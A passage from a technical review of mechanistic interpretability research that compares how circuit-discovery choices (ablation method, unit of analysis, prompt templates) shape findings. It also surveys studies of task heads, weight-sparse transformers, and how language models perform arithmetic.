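- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit itself or everything else

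They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described the IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. In a post with the same title, they add that the circuit's 87% faithfulness depends on how many prompts are used to calculate the ablated heads' average values. Using about four prompts reproduces the figure, and using more gives a higher score. The circuit also scores consistently higher on prompts that name the giver first than on those that name the receiver first.

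The choice of replacement value matters especially when prompts vary. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing an output with its average removes information that varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. In a dataset made from one template, the two names always appear at the same positions, so the averages can preserve this position information and the circuit doesn't have to supply it. If researchers average over several templates with names in different places, the ablation can remove that information. The circuit may then need more edges even if the model processes each prompt exactly as before. Patching in values from a matched corrupted prompt mostly avoids this problem, because both prompts have the same template.

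### How much overlap should we expect?

An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits for two wordings is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same wording overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for language models that judge text, for example by rating its grammar or sentiment from 1 to 5. The circuits for the original and paraphrased instructions overlapped about as much as circuits found on two halves of the same data.

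Paraphrasing the instructions therefore had little or no effect on the overlap beyond the usual variation between samples. Renaming the labels that mark the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably. That makes the labels worth investigating, but we can't tell from the lower overlap whether the old circuit would still work with the new labels.

Changing the answer format had a more obvious effect. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits used to rate texts with those used to give a verdict, such as yes or no, on the same texts. On grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed were in both circuits, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the verdict circuit. They interpret the shared parts as making the judgement and the others, mostly in late layers, as turning it into the requested kind of answer. A different answer format may therefore require different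 components only at the end of the computation.

When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts in their variance study, the average overlap between circuits was 0.80, well above the 0.56 from resampling. It would be surprising if rewording prompts changed circuits less than resampling them, and the two averages aren't directly comparable because the study didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. Resampling with replacement is also a fairly large change to the prompt set, since it leaves out about 37% of the original prompts each time. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under this kind of resampling is above 0.8, which their own circuits generally don't reach.

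### Which template differences have held up?

It is hard to tell whether two mechanisms are the same, partly because researchers have no precise definition of a valid interpretation, as Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Three tests can still rule out some cases where the circuits differ but the mechanisms don't. If the mechanisms do differ, the circuits for two templates should overlap less than circuits found on two halves of the data for one template. In an edge-level evaluation with circuits of equal size, each circuit should do worse on the other template than that template's own circuit does. Swapping internal states between templates, before the model has formed its answer, should disrupt the computation.

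No claim about template-specific circuits has clearly passed all three.

| Claimed difference | Overlap below the baseline? | Does transfer fail? | Do swaps of internal states fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small | Yes, almost no shared edges | Not tested systematically | In one example |
| Name order in IOI in GPT-2 small | Yes, two clear clusters | In one direction | No, swapped position information has a predictable effect |
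| The seven pairs of variants that fail both ways | Yes, a median of 0.45 against 0.58 | In both directions | Not tested |

The transfer evidence is strongest for the seven pairs. Rai and colleagues gave all the circuits in a model the same number of edges, so the size difference that Bayat Makou and colleagues use to explain asymmetric transfer can't explain these failures. A size difference can't explain the one-way failure for name order either.

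Wang and colleagues' swaps of position information support the idea that the two name orders share a mechanism. The swaps reversed the model's answer, as we would expect if both orders use the same later computation with a different position as its input. The signals that Franco and colleagues found would then differ between the two orders because the model identifies the position in different ways before passing it on. Similar swaps at several earlier stages would be a more decisive test, since they would show where, if anywhere, the two orders stop being interchangeable.

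## Does the answer depend on whether heads, neurons or single weights are counted?

A circuit's size and its overlap with other circuits both depend on the units researchers search over. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 26 MLP blocks with 9,216 neurons each. If two prompts use the same block but different neurons, a search over blocks finds complete overlap, while a search over neurons finds none. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured the effect of this choice across six tasks and five models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters each.

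### Stable circuits and specific circuits

The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They ran the search once with heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. They also repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), a method related to EAP-IG that computes gradients by modified rules.

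Consistency is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and compared the damage:

specificity gap = accuracy that task A loses without its own circuit − average accuracy that A loses without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and removing other tasks' circuits one at a time lowers it by an average of 58, the gap is only 2 points and the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

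| Units | Search method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable from prompt to prompt but barely specific to their task, while circuits of neurons vary across prompts but are task-specific. These results come from setting the ablated units to zero. Replacing them with average values gives the same pattern, with somewhat larger gaps.

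The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. With EAP-IG, the head-and-block circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

### How 10% of the components can be most of the model

The coarse circuits are larger than their component counts suggest. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition has 24 components, which is 10% of the total. All 24 are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26, so the circuit contains 92% of the model's MLP neurons. Ablating it removes nearly all the MLP computation, so we should expect performance on every task to fall. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks and some heads.

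This also weakens one of the controls. Li and Subramani compare each ablation with ablating a random set of the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. Gemma has only two MLP blocks outside its addition circuit, which is too few for a matched set.

Circuits show some specificity when they are smaller or contain more heads. At 1% of components, the addition circuit is specific to addition in most models. In the two Gemma models, RelP picks more heads than EAP-IG and the gap rises to about 13 points, but it stays near zero in the other three models. In a stricter test, Li and Subramani kept only components that appeared in every single-prompt circuit for a task, then separated those that two tasks shared from those that only one of them used. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For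 the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

The researchers examined the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B to see what they do. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the MLP blocks in the model. The other three are attention heads, and the researchers used 16 prompts per task to record where each head attends from the end of the prompt.

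- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker that opens the text. Such heads are known as attention sinks, because they park their attention on a token with little content.
- Head 15.18 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, and much of that goes to whatever the task is about: 34% to the digits in addition, 47% to "true" and "false" in the logic task, and 47% to the names in IOI.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the body of the prompt. In multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

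All three could be useful for almost any prompt. This evidence is preliminary because attention patterns don't show what a head does with the information it collects, and the researchers left the 14 MLP blocks for later work.

Someone who searched over heads and blocks with all six tasks pooled could easily find one short list of components that matters for everything from addition to science questions. The list would mostly contain general-purpose parts, even though it would look like a compact circuit for a very broad behaviour. Similar caution applies when two tasks share components. Li and Subramani discuss an earlier finding that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also belong to its circuit for a task about coloured objects. That could mean the tasks share an algorithm, or that both need heads that most tasks need.

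Edges between components give a finer description than a list of components, and circuits of edges look more specific to one task. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, for example, Llama's addition circuit was useless for entity binding. The two tasks may use many of the same blocks with different connections between them. But the tests also differ, because Rai and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, while Li and Subramani ablated the circuit itself. A circuit can contain parts that another task needs and still be unable to perform that task alone.

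### What changes from prompt to prompt

The few neurons that recur across prompts strongly affect accuracy, even though a consistency of 4% suggests that almost every prompt has its own circuit of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, a single prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit has 2,242, under 1% of the model's total. Ablating a task circuit reduces accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons, and the difference averages 57% of the model's original accuracy. So even when neurons are counted, a task can have a small common core, along with a much larger set of neurons that varies between prompts.

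IOI is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. The search covered only MLP neurons, but the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small relies mainly on attention heads. A search limited to MLP neurons can miss most of a mechanism that works by moving information between positions.

The usual candidates for units that are both stable and specific are features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few patterns, or features, from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments in Gemma 2 2B with publicly released autoencoders that have about 16,000 features per layer.

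| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Average consistency | Specificity gap (% of original accuracy) | Average units in a task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 | 2,242 |
| Autoencoder features | 17.3% | 28.3 | 226 |

For comparison, head-and-block circuits in this model were at least 91% consistent on every task, and their gap was −0.2. The feature circuits are about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits and equally specific, but only slightly more consistent. Most of that improvement comes from addition, where consistency rises from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. A longer list of 65,000 features per layer gave no improvement on the three tasks tested.

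Two ablations of IOI features suggest a reason for the low consistency. Ablating the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. However, the second ablation removed roughly four to twelve times as many features, which weakens the comparison.

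Still, their explanation is plausible, and it affects how we should count mechanisms. A feature that stands for "Mary" can't recur on a prompt about Erica and Justin, so the model could apply the same rule to both prompts and still use different features. Low consistency at a fine grain therefore doesn't show that a task needs many mechanisms. To count mechanisms, researchers would have to treat features with the same role as equivalent, which requires already having an account of the mechanism.

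### Heads that name the task

A single head can also send different information on different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads whose output describes the task. They applied the model's final output matrix directly to each head's output and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top tokens for head 16.25 on "The capital city of Japan is" are mostly forms of the word "cities". The head gives nearly the same tokens on "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city", and this suggests that it isn't just echoing the prompt. On a prompt that asks which company makes a product, the same head gives "companies". Other heads give "opposite" when the task is to find an antonym.

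Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For 17 simple tasks, they compared the heads for prompts that gave instructions in ordinary language with the heads for prompts that listed worked examples. On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual question, shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

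The 73% figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly, and the criterion is lenient. A head qualifies for a style if, on at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words describing the task. Swapping the heads' outputs is a better test of whether they do the same job. Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs over prompts in one style, scaled them up, and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect.

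A different group of heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, produces outputs that decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more of the retrieval heads produced the right answer. The lexical task heads apparently signal which fact about Japan the retrieval heads should look up.

A change in wording can also leave a circuit's parts the same but weaken their outputs. On the antonym task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts that asked about the same words. Prompts that the model answered wrongly activated fewer of the lexical task heads, and activated them more weakly. Strengthening the heads' outputs corrected some of these answers.

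An ambiguous example in a prompt can also make the heads for a different task more active. The prompts for one task paired products with their makers, as in "Siri: Apple", but one pair, "Hwasong-6: North Korea", could equally be a product and its country. Prompts with this pair activated the heads for the country task more strongly and tended to activate the intended task's heads less.

Lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism. Restoring their output recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Other heads also carry information about the task, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which instructions and examples relied on mostly different sets of these other heads. The 73% overlap therefore applies to only one type of head, and the whole circuits for the two prompting styles could overlap much less.

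### Models trained to have few connections

In an ordinary model, one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes fine-grained circuits large and hard to read. To try to prevent this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

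Their nodes are very fine-grained. A node can be a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one number and writes one number, has three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node an adjustable number. They keep the nodes whose number is positive and freeze the rest at their average values over the training data. They adjust all the numbers together to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Finally, they look for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a fixed error of 0.15, which means the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

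Their best-known circuit closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

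They interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

| Task | Circuit | All connections between its main parts and the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Close a flat or a nested list | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283, plus 1,217 for parts omitted from the simplified circuit |
| Tell whether a variable holds a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

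The list circuit also described the model accurately on unfamiliar prompts, even when the model's answers became wrong. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a second head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, while an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. The complete sparse model made both errors, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

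These three circuits are probably smaller than is typical, because Gao and colleagues chose them for their apparent simplicity. They tested 20 tasks but report the sizes of the other circuits only as averages. All 20 tasks ask for a choice between two continuations, such as whether a loop that begins with "for" or "while" needs "in" or a colon. The circuit for closing strings only has to recognise which of two marks should end a string, not that the string should end.

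### What a single weight is for

A circuit shows what a weight contributes to one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a weight has a single use that can be described across all the text a model is trained on. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

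Each rule was tested by keeping the weight only where the rule applies and removing it elsewhere, then doing the reverse. Suppose keeping the weight only where the rule applies undoes 90% of the damage from removing it everywhere, and keeping it only elsewhere undoes 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which are both 0.9 here. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest count also required the rule to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text.

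| Model | Nonzero weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, higher than these results. Among weights with a large effect on the sparse models' predictions, about a quarter passed. Most nonzero weights therefore have no short description of this kind, although the test can't detect every sensible use. Its rules refer mostly to the current word and its neighbours, so they could miss a weight that matters only inside an open string.

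Even a neuron with an obvious label can have several functions. One neuron in the sparse code model responds mainly to numbers, but the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. Prompts with short and long numbers therefore use the same part if researchers count neurons, but different parts if they count weights.

### Does compactness come from the model or from the tasks?

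Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models that predict code equally well, using the same 20 tasks and the same pruning method. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Since the tasks were the same, their narrowness can't explain this difference. The method of counting may explain part of it. The connections between four nodes and four others count as 16 edges in an ordinary model, but in a sparse model only those with nonzero weights count.

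The circuits' small absolute size is probably due in large part to the narrow tasks. When Wu and colleagues tested these sparse models on several templates for closing strings, the circuits still differed by template, so a circuit for the broader task would presumably need more than 12 nodes. Gao and colleagues did not measure how circuits grow as prompts become more varied. Their task list contains a small test of this, with one version of the variable task that always uses the name "current" and another that uses different names, but they interpreted only the fixed-name version.

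Gao and colleagues' ablation method makes their circuits more complete than some methods would. Activation patching, for example, overlooks parts that carry something both paired prompts share, such as a variable's name. Gao and colleagues instead freeze parts at their average over all the training data, which removes the name, so the search has to put those parts back into the circuit. In early experiments, they found that patching gave good scores more easily but produced less satisfying circuits. They also acknowledge that their own circuits fail stricter tests, in which irrelevant parts take on values from random text instead of a constant average.

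Extending the method to broader behaviour would take a lot of computation, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. Even under optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large circuits at this level of detail.

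## Is there a compact circuit for arithmetic?

Arithmetic covers far more cases than a choice between two names or two quotation marks. With whole numbers from 0 to 300, addition alone has about 90,000 problems. A model would need a huge circuit to memorise the answers, but might need only a small one to carry out a general procedure. Published evidence suggests that models do something in between, and researchers disagree about how close this is to a general procedure.

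Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched for arithmetic circuits in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6B). Their prompts have the form "226 - 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operators (division drops the remainder). They kept only problems that the model solved and whose numbers and answers were single tokens. To find the important attention heads and MLP blocks, they used activation patching, replacing activations with those from another random problem, such as "21 + 17 =".

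In Llama3-8B, the first MLP block adds numerical information to each number's vector. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the "=" sign, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the residual stream succeeds only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

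| Operator | Attention heads in the circuit | Faithfulness | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 | 96% |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 | 84% |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 | 92% |

Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuits. Each circuit has few attention heads but includes every MLP block in the model, much like the addition circuits that Li and Subramani found. Whether arithmetic has a compact circuit therefore depends on how many neurons in those blocks it needs.

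### Counting the neurons

For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second half of Llama3-8B by their effect at the "=" sign. Faithfulness was high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of these layers (about 1.5% of the layer, or 3,200 neurons per operator) and set the rest to their average values. The MLP blocks in the first half of the model kept all their neurons in this test, although in a separate test 1% of the neurons in the first block were enough. The 3,200 neurons are therefore only the part of the circuit that produces the answer.

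Their version of faithfulness is also fairly lenient. It is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. Suppose the isolated circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong number a logit of 20, for a ratio of 0.95. If the ratio is 0.5 in the fully ablated model and 1 in the full model, faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9, even though the circuit gives the wrong answer. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit solves 96% of the problems.

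The four operators use partly different neurons. Nikankin and colleagues say that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, but this is inconsistent with the average Jaccard overlap of 0.54 that they report between the neuron sets for two operators. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240, so only about 30% of either set is missing from the other. The share missing from all three other sets can't be larger than that. The 45% probably comes from subtracting 0.54 from 1. At that overlap, a circuit for two operators would need about 4,160 neurons, 30% more than a circuit for one.

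### How loose rules can single out 158

Most of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. On subtraction problems, one neuron in layer 24 is most active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such a pattern a heuristic, and they looked for five types:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range
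- a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, as when the first number is even
- a number or the result has certain digits, such as a 5 in the middle
- the two numbers are equal
- in division, the result is one of a few values, such as 4, 5 or 7

The test for whether a neuron follows a rule compares all the problems that fit the rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules about the result, the test also takes into account how much the neuron's output favours the right answer. A neuron counts as following the rule if the two sets share at least 60% of their problems. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator follow at least one rule. The standard allows many exceptions, which matter when the model makes mistakes.

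Several rules together can give the answer to "226 - 68 =", although no single rule can. In this simplified example, each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it. The range comes from the real neuron in layer 24, and the other two rules are invented examples of the types above.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
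| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No other number from 0 to 300 fits all three rules, so 158 gets the largest total boost. The real model adds up boosts of different sizes from many more neurons. Some neurons also act indirectly, responding to just one of the two numbers and producing output that later neurons use.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It can cover a large number of problems with relatively few neurons because each rule applies to many problems and the model combines many rules to solve each one.

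### Removing the rules

If the model uses these rules, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly harm the problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. We would expect only a partial loss if other rules still support the right answer.

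They then removed neurons from several rules at once, choosing the rules that applied to each problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined. The labels therefore predict which problems a neuron matters for. We can't tell from this test whether the neurons compute their patterns separately or all read them from one internal representation of the result.

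The explanation of the model's errors is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it didn't. On average, more rules applied to the unsolved problems, although they had expected fewer. The combined boost to the right answer was slightly smaller on those problems, which suggests that some neurons didn't respond when they should have, or responded but boosted the right answer only a little. But an error also requires a wrong answer to receive a larger boost, and they measured only the boost to the right answer.

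The evidence for the smaller models covers only a narrow set of problems. Pythia-6.9B solved 4% of the subtraction problems and GPT-J solved 9%, and the circuits describe only those successes.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, they found that the vector for a number combines its size with its position on several circles. A circle with period 10, for example, returns to its starting point every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. They used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and modelled the vector for a number a as

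helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine values in the brackets are a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. C is a matrix, fitted to the model's vectors, that turns these values into a vector in the residual stream. An ordinary helix combines a line with one circle, and this version uses four circles.

On such a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, as on a clock face. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 puts 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. The sum is 1.5 turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle with period 100, the angles add to 0.95 of a turn. That would identify 95 if the vectors were exact, but neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so a small error there is less likely to change the last digit.

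According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J computes a sum in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14–18 produce the helix for the sum.
4. The MLP blocks in layers 19–27 turn this helix into logits for the possible answers.

To test the first step, they changed one number in a problem and ran GPT-J on it, replacing the changed number's vector with the fitted helix for the original number. They then measured how much the original answer's logit rose. For comparison, they did the same with the full original vector and with a version of it reduced to the nine directions along which the vectors vary most.

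| Task | Complete vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, dropping the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix works very well for addition and for subtracting 23. It does worse than the nine main directions on division, multiplication and the equation, so the vectors probably contain other information that those tasks need. These variants are also narrow, since the amount subtracted is always 23 and the divisor is always 5 or 2.

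The evidence for the third step is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helix for the sum appears at the last position and affects the answer, but they couldn't isolate the computation that produces it. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos(x)cos(y) − sin(x)sin(y)

Other methods could produce the same helix. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum accounts for less of the answer than it does in the other two models, so that model may use additional methods.

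The procedure does help to explain GPT-J's errors. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the number is exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers that are 10 away from the right answer, with the same last digit and roughly the same size, also score highly. Failing to carry a 1 would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to at least 10, and these errors were not significantly more common on such problems.

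### Two routes to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the same sum, 36 + 59. They trained a separate network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using features that are each active on few inputs, then traced how the features active on this prompt affected one another and the answer.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two main routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the result by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The researchers compare such features to entries in a memorised addition table. The two routes combine to give 95.

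The researchers tested this account by suppressing the feature for the last digit of 36. The last-digit route broke down, but the estimate of size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the feature for the last digit of 59 would give 92, as if both numbers ended in 6. The model answered 91 instead, so the exact wrong answers are hard to interpret.

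To detect a particular sum, the model needs an intermediate step, which features like the entries in an addition table provide. Without that step, a feature could only add an input from each number and become active when the total is positive. Suppose such a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both totals are positive, so adding them together gives a positive result. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same result because they use the same four inputs, so at least one of them must also be positive. The feature therefore also responds to a problem whose sum isn't 5.

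The last-digit feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. The measurement started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the predicted end was minute 45. In a list of references, the feature was active before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

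These examples give some of the best evidence that part of an arithmetic circuit works on very different prompts. But the researchers found them by looking at texts where the feature was active, so we don't know how often the model uses other features when a text requires addition. Each context also needs its own parts to recognise that the text calls for addition and to find the numbers, and the researchers left those parts mostly unexplained.

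### Do the three accounts conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing different parts of the same computation. The rules may describe single neurons, while the helix describes the information those neurons share. For example, a neuron that promotes results ending in 8 could get its information from the helix's circle with period 10, and one that promotes results between 150 and 180 could use the number's size. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to many important neurons rises and falls with the periods of the helix. Replacing those inputs with values from a fitted formula preserved about 75% of the performance.

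The two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit this picture in part. The last-digit route does the same job as the circle with period 10, and the other route handles size. But some of Claude's important features respond to numbers with particular first digits, and a few circles can't describe these features well.

*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier findings that models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. This happens even in Llama 3 8B, where a number such as 347 is a single token.

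Researchers still disagree about whether the model computes the sum as a whole. "Procedure" is a fair description if the model first produces one representation of the sum and later neurons only read from it. "Bag of heuristics" fits better if many neurons each work out their own fact about the result directly from the two numbers. GPT-J's results on small sums favour the first description, because a helix for the sum alone can replace much of the information at the last position. The result is weaker in Llama3.1-8B, so the second description is harder to rule out there.

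The prompts may also have influenced the conclusions. Both studies used GPT-J, but it solved 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition problems and only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues'. The first set uses numbers up to 99 and includes an instruction to output only a number, while the second goes up to 300 and has no instruction. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100. The model could therefore use a simple procedure for two-digit numbers that works poorly, or not at all, for larger ones.

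The accounts agree better on the circuit's size. GPT-J still solved 80% of the sums when Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons (1% of the total) and set the others to their averages. In a smaller model that the Anthropic researchers also studied, 2,931 features were prominent across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A circuit for small sums is therefore compact compared with the model or with a list of 10,000 memorised answers, but far larger than the 12-node circuit that closes strings in Gao and colleagues' sparse model. Longer numbers, which take several tokens, need to be tested separately.

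### The same sums in words

Rai and colleagues found that addition circuits in Llama transfer between equations and questions in English, but their questions still contained digits. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, replaced the digits with words. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Half the problems had two terms and half had three, and the numbers had two or three digits.

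To find a circuit for each format, they compared each problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, so 44 + 22 became 44 − 22. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last position contributed to the model's preference between its answers to the two versions, whether or not those answers were right. They kept the top 1% of neurons. Both versions contain the same numbers, so the search mostly leaves out neurons that only represent those numbers.

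| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit | Approximate share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

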